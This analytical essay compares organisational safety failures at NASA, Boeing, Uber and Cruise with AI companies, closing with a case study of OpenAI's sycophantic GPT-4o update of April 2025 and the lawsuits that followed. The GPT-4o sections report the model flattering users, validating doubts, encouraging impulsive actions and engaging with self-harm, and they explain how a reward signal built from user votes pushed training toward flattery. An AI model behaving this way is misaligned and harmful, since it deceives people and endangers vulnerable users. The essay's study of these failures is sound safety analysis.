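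The way people describe a near miss also affects how they respond to it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people take more risks when they see it as a disaster that didn't happen, and fewer when they see it as one that almost did. Mulloy and Boisjoly disagreed in a similar way about the same blackened grease. Leaders can influence which description prevails. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of anomalies on unmanned NASA missions from 1989 to 2010, in which NASA was better at recognising near misses when its leaders emphasised safety.

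### The 737 MAX

When Airbus announced the A320neo, Boeing could compete by designing a new aircraft or by modifying the 737 again. Modifying it was faster and cheaper, and certification as a variant would spare airlines expensive simulator training. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of the 737, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020).

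The 737 MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added MCAS, software that pushed the nose down when the plane pitched up too steeply. MCAS began as a minor system for rare situations. During development, Boeing gave it more control over the plane and let it rely on a single sensor, so one false reading could set it off. That happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Lincoln Daily News' *Boeing, FAA failures to blame for 737 MAX crashes* gives the death tolls as 189 and 157.

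The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had left much of the safety analysis and certification to Boeing employees acting as its representatives. This was practical because nobody knew the aircraft better, but Boeing paid their salaries. Congressional investigators found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers' concerns. Past success reassured people here too. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart et al., 2026) reports that Boeing pointed regulators to the system's good record in a military tanker, although the version in the MAX had key differences.

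The three-part test is more useful when applied to each decision separately. Modifying an old aircraft was not in itself a decision-level failure, because a modified aircraft can be safe. The MAX returned to service in late 2020 with software that compares two sensors.

Relying on one sensor probably does meet the test. AirInsight (2020) reports that the House committee concluded Boeing had dismissed or inadequately addressed its own staff's concerns about MCAS. In 2015, one employee had asked specifically whether a single sensor failure could cause trouble. Using a second sensor was feasible and would very probably have prevented both crashes.

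The decision to keep the 737 MAX flying after the first crash is the clearest case. Boeing had identified the danger by November 2018, when it sent airlines a bulletin about false sensor readings that could push the nose down. Boeing and the FAA relied on pilots to follow the procedure, and the plane was grounded only after the second crash. Grounding it earlier would have saved the 157 people on the Ethiopian flight.

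### Four mechanisms and the evidence for them in AI companies

Barkett and colleagues find four mechanisms in these disasters and in the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979:

- Production pressure makes safety work look like delay, until the people urging caution have to prove their case.
- False assurance from past success is the belief that a lack of disasters proves safety.
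- Structural secrecy arises when the ordinary division of labour and chain of reporting keep warnings from people who could act on them.
- Erosion of independent oversight is the gradual loss of distance between a regulator and the industry it regulates.

They argue that AI companies show all four, but their evidence is much better for some than for others.

AI companies plainly compete, but the paper also claims that the burden of proof has shifted in a way "structurally identical" to the shift at NASA. Establishing that would require evidence of what happens in launch meetings, and the paper cites four works, three of which date from 2014 to 2018 and are about AI races in general. At least one recent decision counts against the claim. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on Astra because it couldn't rule out a critical hacking ability. If NASA had applied that rule on 27 January 1986,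 the doubts of Thiokol's engineers would have been enough to postpone the Challenger launch.

As evidence of false assurance, the paper cites research on models that do well on tests yet behave badly in ways the tests don't measure, and it mentions the break-in at Hugging Face. This is good evidence that tests and barriers fail, but it doesn't show that leaders relaxed their standards because earlier releases had gone well. The paper also claims that each uneventful generation makes stricter standards harder to argue for, but the source it cites is from 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

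The main evidence for structural secrecy is a series of public resignations by safety researchers who said their companies put products first. If the researchers are right, company leaders may well have heard the concerns and given them too little weight. That is a serious problem, but it differs from Aldrich's situation, because he never heard the objection.

The evidence on oversight is the strongest. AI companies write their own safety frameworks, run the tests and decide whether they have passed, which anyone can confirm by reading the frameworks. This closely resembles Boeing's case, although "erosion" is a slightly odd word for it because AI companies never had a regulator like the FAA.

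Barkett and colleagues chose disasters with unusually full records, and acknowledge that these show "how the dynamics operate, not how often they end in failure". The case studies leave out any organisation that had all four mechanisms and avoided disaster, like inquiries that collect only the warnings that came true. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found similar dynamics in industries from oil to healthcare, but these dynamics could be common and still rarely lead to disaster.

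They also admit that the evidence from AI companies is consistent with ordinary learning as well as with drift. They suggest a way to tell the two apart, which would be a much better test than another comparison with NASA. Changes to a company's safety framework should follow new safety information if the company is learning, and competitive events if its standards are drifting.

One of their central claims, that organisations can follow every safety procedure and still drift into disaster, only partly fits Challenger. NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, but it apparently didn't.

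### Normal accidents and safety culture

A rival theory leaves much less room for leaders' decisions. Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in some systems. These systems are complex, so their parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee. They are also tightly coupled, so one fault leads to the next before anyone can intervene. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and the operators faced contradictory instrument readings. If Perrow is right, leaders' most important decision about such a system is whether to run it at all.

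The sociologist Andrew Hopkins replied in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001) that management failures explain even that accident. Kroll and colleagues accept Perrow's point that a system can fail while every part works as specified, but they call it a misconception that such disasters are unforeseeable. Challenger fits Perrow's theory poorly, because engineers had for years measured damage to the part that failed. The 737 MAX fits a little better, since MCAS did what its designers had specified when it received a false reading, but a broken sensor is about the easiest fault to foresee.

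Other researchers study high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous systems with few accidents. Kroll and colleagues write that these organisations investigate small irregularities, build in overlapping checks, value maintenance and look for causes before someone to blame. They illustrate the danger of rushed work with an example from SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme for keeping submarine hulls watertight. They report that the only covered vessel lost since the programme began was the USS Scorpion, which had returned to sea after an overhaul that left out safety-critical work. Learning from successful organisations can mislead, however, because some may simply have been lucky. NASA had completed 24 successful shuttle launches before it lost Challenger in January 1986.

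Copying their habits is also harder than it sounds. Kroll and colleagues warn that a company can't install a safety culture the way it installs an operating system. Appointing an official critic, for instance, does little if everyone treats the criticism as a formality. Permission to speak isn't enough either. Hardy testified that anyone on the call could object, and Boisjoly agreed that he'd had his say.

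They argue that it matters more whether the organisation has agreed in advance to treat certain concerns as decisive. Large internet companies do this with an "error budget", an agreed amount of unreliability. Once a service exceeds it, the company delays new features. Managers can usually overrule the budget, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review afterwards. NASA's launch constraint was a similar commitment on paper, but Mulloy, who had imposed it, could also waive it by himself. He did so for six launches in a row before Challenger, without Aldrich knowing.

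## Uber and Cruise self-driving cars

Self-driving cars record what their software detects, which helps investigators tell a technical fault from a bad decision. Two accidents led to unusually detailed investigations. An Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, and a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), dragged a woman along a San Francisco street in October 2023.

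### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo SUV driven by Uber's experimental software was approaching at about 44 mph. Uber employed an operator to sit behind the wheel, watch the road and take over in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone.

In the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent US agency, set out what the software detected:

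| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
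| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors worked, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it had no record that she had been moving steadily across the road. The software's designers also hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

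The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking. The pause gave the software time to check that the danger was real and gave the operator time to act, although no alert sounded during it. By then, avoiding Herzberg would have required harder braking than Uber allowed. In that situation, the software was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gently, rather than brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. The operator looked up about a second before impact and grabbed the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

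### Three choices Uber had made

The Volvo came with an emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled it whenever Uber's own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. But Uber's replacement was worse in some respects than Volvo's system.

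Volvo's automatic braking would very probably have saved Herzberg's life. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how she walked. With the braking on, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an obvious interest in the result, and it assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Uber's car was also going slightly faster than 43 mph, the top speed at which the system was supposed to handle pedestrians. But the British organisation Thatcham Research repeated the scenario on a closed track, with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard Volvo at the same speed either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

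Uber added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. It also limited how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that, within those limits, braking from the moment of the alarm, even without the delay, would have reduced the impact speed only to between 30 and 35 mph. Recognising Herzberg earlier would have helped much more. By September 2018 Uber had rewritten the software to remember an object's earlier positions and to allow for jaywalkers. In Uber's own simulation, the new version identified her 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

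Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to log the software's behaviour on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made logging easier and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. According to Fortune (2019), other companies, including Cruise, used two people.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react in time. While the car was moving, this operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards her phone. She had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. Research on automation consistently finds that people are poor at monitoring a machine for failures, and worse when failures are rare. Her inattention was her own fault, but Uber could have predicted that some operators would stop paying attention.

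### Robbie Miller's email

On 13 March 2018, five days before the fatal crash, an operations manager named Robbie Miller emailed Uber's leaders to warn them about safety problems in the test programme. According to Gizmodo, the recipients were Eric Meyhofer, the head of the self-driving unit, Jon Thomason, its vice president of software, and five lawyers and executives. SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018) quotes Miller as writing that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February". Fortune (2018) reported that he blamed both the technology and the people supervising it, and called for "a culture rooted in safety". He also proposed putting a second person back in each car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018).

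Miller's damage figure is hard to reconcile with Uber's records, which list 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode over about 18 months. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car. He may have counted small scrapes, or damage that happened while a person was driving. His complaint about the operators has better support. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones and dismissed nine of them. Every car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage unless they suspected a violation. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

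Uber's decision to keep testing with one operator after Miller's email meets the three-part test. He had warned the head of the unit about the people supervising the cars, and Uber had used two operators per car until about five months earlier. The five days between the email and the crash weren't long to reorganise a test programme, but Uber could have paused testing while it did so, as it did on all public roads the day after the crash.

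A second person would probably have saved Herzberg, though this is less certain. That person might have spotted her or told the operator to put the phone down. But Uber's records of phone violations begin months before the switch to one operator, so some of the offenders may have had a colleague beside them at the time.

Disabling Volvo's braking is closer to what people usually mean by switching off a working safeguard, but it fits the test less neatly because the NTSB report doesn't describe anyone at Uber objecting to the decision beforehand. There is strong evidence that the braking would have made a difference. There was also a feasible alternative. After the crash, Uber changed its radars' frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system should take priority, and nine months later it resumed testing with both systems running.

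Uber knew that people cross roads away from crosswalks, since it trained its operators to expect them and the operators met them routinely. Knowing about this hazard is not quite the same as being warned that the software couldn't handle it. One reason nobody gave such a warning may be that it was hardly anyone's job. Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations handled safety as an extra duty, without experience in the field. The lack of a warning therefore looks more like a result of how leaders chose to run the unit than an excuse for them.

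The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". It also cited Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The order is debatable because naming the operator first resembles the habit of stopping at the person closest to the accident, though the Board also examined the people who had put her alone in that car.

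### The accident in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in a Nissan struck a pedestrian who had entered a San Francisco crosswalk against the light. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then moved forward about 20 feet with her trapped underneath.

Cruise says that its car couldn't have avoided hitting the pedestrian, but that the software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Cruise had programmed its cars to respond to a side impact by driving up to 100 feet or a full block to find a safe place to pull over. That is sensible after a minor collision, but very dangerous when someone is under the car. This car stopped sooner because it detected interference with a tyre.

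The most detailed account comes from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and GM hired to investigate Cruise's response. Its lawyers collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, and Cruise (2024) published their review. The lawyers didn't assess whether the cars were safe. They describe no earlier warning about this fault, but they weren't looking for one. On that evidence, the dragging was a technical failure rather than a failure of decision-making. That conclusion might change if it emerged that an engineer had reported the same behaviour in testing.

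The next day, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether to take the cars off the road until they had a quick fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided that the data didn't justify it, given the fleet's overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the accident an "edge case", or extremely rare event. He and West had a specific warning and a feasible alternative. But as far as is publicly known, nobody else was dragged before California stopped the cars three weeks later, so no harm followed and this wasn't a decision-level failure. It may still have been a bad risk that turned out well by luck.

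### What Cruise told reporters and regulators

At 3:45 on the morning after the accident, an engineer told colleagues that, based on technical data, the car had probably moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 people attended a 6:00 meeting where this was discussed, and senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45. The leaders chose not to correct what the company had told the press. For hours afterwards, Cruise's staff kept telling reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian" and showing them a video that ended before the car dragged the woman.

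This was partly because early news stories had blamed Cruise for the entire accident and left out the Nissan. Cruise's leaders were determined to correct that, and feared that mentioning the dragging would start another round of bad coverage. The head of communications argued that Cruise had no obligation to tell the press anything. A *Forbes* reporter asked about the dragging on 5 October, and Cruise decided not to answer. The reporter's article the next day appears to have been the first public report of the dragging.

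With regulators, Cruise's staff instead planned to play the full 45-second video, which showed the dragging, and let officials ask questions. They didn't mention the dragging themselves. In three of the meetings on 3 October, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly or in full. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said Cruise had shown it only part of the accident and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise's technical staff couldn't establish which video the DMV had seen. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, received the full video within hours. Cruise employees said they discussed the dragging openly with the city's police, fire and transport departments.

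Cruise's lawyers concluded in their review that the evidence didn't establish an intention to mislead regulators. They blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. These findings are more complicated than a cover-up, and some news coverage seems to have missed that. The software engineer Dan Luu read five news stories about the review and suspected that four were written by people who hadn't read it.

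The review is limited because the lawyers were working for the companies under scrutiny and didn't interview any of the regulators. Later events also make the finding on intent look generous. In a November 2024 agreement with the Justice Department, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The report had left out the dragging. Cruise had already agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports.

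The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023. Cruise then paused its driverless service in every city and its chief executive resigned, according to OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024). CBT News adds that Cruise lost its co-founders and nine other leaders, and laid off 24% of its workforce. By January 2024 the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were investigating the company, according to Fortune (2024). GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money it would take to expand.

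The three-part test applies here to harm to the company, because nothing Cruise said on 3 October could have undone the woman's injuries. Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging before the meetings and could have had someone mention it. Cruise's lawyers called the suspension a direct result of a "self-inflicted wound". They were probably right about the timing and the loss of trust, although the DMV might have suspended the permit over the dragging alone. The closure is harder to attribute to the silence about the dragging, because robotaxis were expensive and GM might have given up on them anyway.

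Public safety also suffered, because a regulator can't judge whether a car should stay on the road without knowing what it did. For some of the three weeks before the suspension, the officials who could overrule Vogt and West may not have had the facts they needed to do so.

### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, shows that a company can run driverless cars on a large scale with few serious crashes. According to Waymo's own figures, its cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas by the end of June 2026. They had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, and 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in those areas.

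These figures come from the company itself, but outside research reached a similar conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, compared about 50 million Waymo miles with human driving in the same places. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 81% fewer injury crashes per mile and 68% fewer crashes overall. The overall reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where there was less data, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. Quartz (2026) also notes that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, so the results may not apply to other roads.

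Crash rates can't show whether Waymo was better managed than Uber or Cruise, although it may have been. Waymo's sensors, maps and software also differ from theirs, and its latest figures come more than eight years after the Tempe crash.

Cruise also hadn't driven far enough for a useful comparison. Its cars had covered a little over five million miles when the accident happened, whereas Waymo's now drive more than four million every week. Waymo's figures imply that human drivers would have had about 58 serious crashes in 271 million miles, or about one every 4.7 million. One serious crash in the distance Cruise had driven is about what human drivers might have had, so it can't show whether Cruise's cars were more or less dangerous than people.

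Uber changed both its technology and its management practices after the crash, so comparing its safety before and after can't separate their effects. By the time it resumed testing, it had revised the software, put two people back in each car, added cameras that alerted distracted operators, and set up a separate safety department. As of the NTSB's report, it was also testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph.

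## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as a single-minded pursuit of human approval. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) mentions a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

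OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company published this account on 2 May, a week after the release. It is unusually frank about the disagreement before the launch, when some of OpenAI's experts were uneasy about the model even though it had done well in its tests.

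### How users' votes led to flattery

Late in training, a model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and the training process makes high-scoring answers more likely. One signal might reflect whether an answer is correct, and another whether it is safe. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts.

For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The votes are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to vote for answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the new signal and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

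An example with invented scores shows how this can happen. Suppose someone asks about a bad business plan, and training compares an honest answer with a flattering one.

| | Main signal | Users' votes | Total if votes count for 20% | Total if votes count for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Flattering answer | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

The flattering answer scores higher overall once the votes count for more than 37.5% of the total, although the main signal still favours the honest answer as strongly as before.

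OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations, and memory made the flattery worse in some cases. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone. Neither OpenAI nor the Times describes anyone warning that the combination would cause problems, so on the available evidence the training error was a technical failure. That conclusion does not extend to the decision to release the update.

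### Why OpenAI launched it

OpenAI checked the update in several ways. Its offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. Results also looked good in its A/B test, in which a small number of users received the new version while others kept the old one. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned had become an important measure for the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT.

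OpenAI's experts also tested the model by talking to it, which the company calls a "vibe check". Some said it "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

The Times investigation, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes a clearer warning. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too prone to prolonging conversations and validating users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if that discussion was never included in the formal review. OpenAI had an interest in describing the warning as vague, and some of the employees spoke anonymously. The company's records might resolve the discrepancy. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI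 for documents on subjects including sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

No test in the launch process measured flattery. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and its published rules for model behavior discouraged sycophancy. Its rival Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. Under the three-part test, OpenAI fairly clearly had both a warning and an alternative. It is less clear that a test for sycophancy alone would have made a difference, because OpenAI mostly used its existing tests for deception and hallucination (invented facts) to track progress, and a bad score didn't directly stop a launch.

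OpenAI's automated tests and A/B tests looked good, but its testers were uneasy. The company went with the test results, and later called this "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison agreed. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) wrote that the biggest mistake of the episode was letting those results overrule the testers' vibe checks.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users started complaining immediately, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that there was a problem with the model's behavior. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

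### Does a vague warning count?

If the Times is right about the Slack channel, OpenAI had a specific warning. In OpenAI's own account, testers described the model as "slightly off", which doesn't identify a danger, so the decision to release it is harder to judge. Testers may dislike a new tone for reasons unrelated to safety, and a company that halted a release for every vague objection would rarely release anything.

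However, OpenAI could learn very little about flattery from the good results. The A/B test measured whether people liked the model and came back, and flattery can make both more likely. OpenAI's A/B tests also count thumbs-up votes, which the company had just used to train the model. A model trained to get thumbs-up votes should get more of them whether or not its answers are better.

In an example with hypothetical numbers, one update in ten is seriously sycophantic, and sycophantic updates do just as well in A/B tests as sound ones. A good A/B result then leaves the risk at 10%. Testers say "slightly off" about 60% of sycophantic updates and 15% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 updates, they would flag 60 of the 100 sycophantic ones and 135 of the 900 sound ones. A flagged update would have a 60 in 195 chance of being sycophantic, or about 31%, so even a vague complaint would roughly triple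 the estimated risk.

The result depends heavily on how often testers raise false alarms. If they also flagged half of the updates that were fine, the risk would rise only from 10% to about 12%. OpenAI hasn't said how often its testers had disliked versions that turned out to be fine.

A 31% risk wouldn't justify abandoning months of work, but it would easily justify spending a few days asking the testers what bothered them and trying the model on some terrible business plans. A vague warning should count when responding to it takes little time. Roger Boisjoly at Thiokol couldn't quantify the danger to Challenger either, although he could name the part that would fail.

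By this standard, the launch was a decision-level failure, though apparently a mild one. It meets the first two conditions of the three-part test even on OpenAI's version of events. The company could have kept the old model for another week with little downside, and a closer look would probably have made a difference, since ordinary users noticed the flattery almost at once. Evidence of serious harm from the update itself is missing. People received bad advice and empty praise for a few days, but neither account connects a particular injury to HH.

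### The version OpenAI restored

OpenAI's choice of a replacement for HH may have done more damage. The company restored a version from late March, known internally as GG, and described its answers as "more balanced". But Altman had written publicly that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. GPT-4o remained the default model until August.

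By then OpenAI's leaders had other warnings. In March, Altman and his colleagues received many strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and he asked a few senior staff to investigate. That month, researchers from OpenAI and MIT published a study in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't establish that ChatGPT harmed them, because lonely or troubled people may use it more.

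The safety researchers suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the researchers weren't sure how hard to push the product team, and that some colleagues thought the study was too small and badly designed. The idea was dropped for months. Break reminders are easy to add, so even weak evidence might have justified them, but a reminder may not do much for someone who believes that a chatbot has revealed the secrets of the universe.

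Concern about vulnerable users went back even further, to 2020, when Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested an earlier model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The model sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She later said that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She may have put this more strongly in hindsight, but the tests and the internal debate about companion chatbots took place at the time.

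The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. OpenAI therefore had a stronger warning before restoring GG than before releasing HH, and the harm that followed may have been more serious. It is uncertain whether going back to a version older than GG would have made a difference. The worrying emails arrived in March and GG came out only late that month, so earlier versions probably encouraged some of the same behaviour.

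OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some of them would have been ill without ChatGPT, and the estimate comes from a sample of conversations held after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. Even so, the estimate shows that a small change in how the model treats vulnerable people can affect a very large number of them.

### The first release of GPT-4o

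In July 2024, nine months before the April update, the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o's safety tests to meet its May launch date. The report relied on three anonymous employees, according to Ayag's summary for the news site Rappler. One said OpenAI had arranged a party to celebrate the release before it knew whether the model was safe. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, replied that the company "didn't cut corners", though she acknowledged the strain on staff. OpenAI had arranged for human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

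Later lawsuits make stronger claims. Florida claims that OpenAI replaced months of testing with a one-week evaluation, that it moved the launch to the day before a Google announcement, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time. Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* adds that, according to the suit, OpenAI's team for catastrophic risks later called the process "squeezed" and "not the best way to do it". These are allegations, and they aren't fully independent of the newspaper report, since Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) uses the same employee's remark about the party.

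Even if OpenAI rushed its tests in 2024, another two months might not have revealed that the model flattered lonely people. In 2025, the safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and tests of the most severe risks measured whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. More tests of this kind would have been unlikely to reveal the flattery, but testers might have noticed it if they had time to hold long, emotional conversations with the model. A court would need to know which tests the staff wanted to run before deciding whether the delay would have helped.

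### Raine v. OpenAI and the other lawsuits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August, and the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported their claim that Altman had brought GPT-4o's 2024 launch forward to compete with Google. The April update can't have contributed to Adam's death, because OpenAI released it two weeks later.

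Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed for the family, focuses on changes to the model's rules. Since 2022, ChatGPT's guidelines had required it to refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI instructed it to stay in such conversations. TIME quotes both versions. The newer one also banned encouraging or enabling self-harm, and the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the two instructions contradictory. The complaint alleges that in February 2025 OpenAI also removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content, and that Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April.

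The family says OpenAI made these changes to increase engagement. A more charitable explanation is that a flat refusal could leave someone in crisis feeling rejected. But if staff warned that the new rules were dangerous, the changes would come much closer to disabling a working safeguard than anything in the April update did.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It argues that he broke its terms of use, that he had first thought about suicide at 11, and that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*). Edelson replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to know whether a refusal would have saved him, but they also make the need for a safeguard clearer.

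Many other cases followed. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists Raine among a dozen that a California court agreed to handle together in early 2026. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* put the number at 18 or more by June. A separate federal case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself in August 2025. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a judge let it proceed in April 2026, ruling only that it didn't duplicate a related state case.

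State governments also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states treat sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement. Oregon sued for at least $2 billion on 17 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026).

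The families' cases were still before the San Francisco court on 1 December 2026, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* described relatives waiting to learn whether the law could hold the company responsible. A basic issue is whether ChatGPT is a product. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) notes that OpenAI calls it a "software based service", and traditional product liability law doesn't cover services. If the courts accept that description, they may never have to decide whether OpenAI could have designed a safer chatbot.

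### Did OpenAI keep its promises?

OpenAI's most important promise in May 2025 was to let behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality problems, block a launch. It said it would block a launch based on testers' impressions alone, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, try some updates on volunteers first, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

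Later models behaved better. GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, was less validating and challenged delusional thinking more often. Stanford psychiatrists working with the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT laboratory also found a significant improvement in simulated crises. These results suggest that OpenAI took the problem seriously, but they don't show whether testers can now stop a launch.

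The pressure that had favoured HH soon returned. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". He said the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. OpenAI says it wants "healthy engagement" and that people return because ChatGPT is useful, which is often true. A growth target doesn't break that promise, but it gives managers a reason to prefer whichever version brings people back, and flattery can bring people back.

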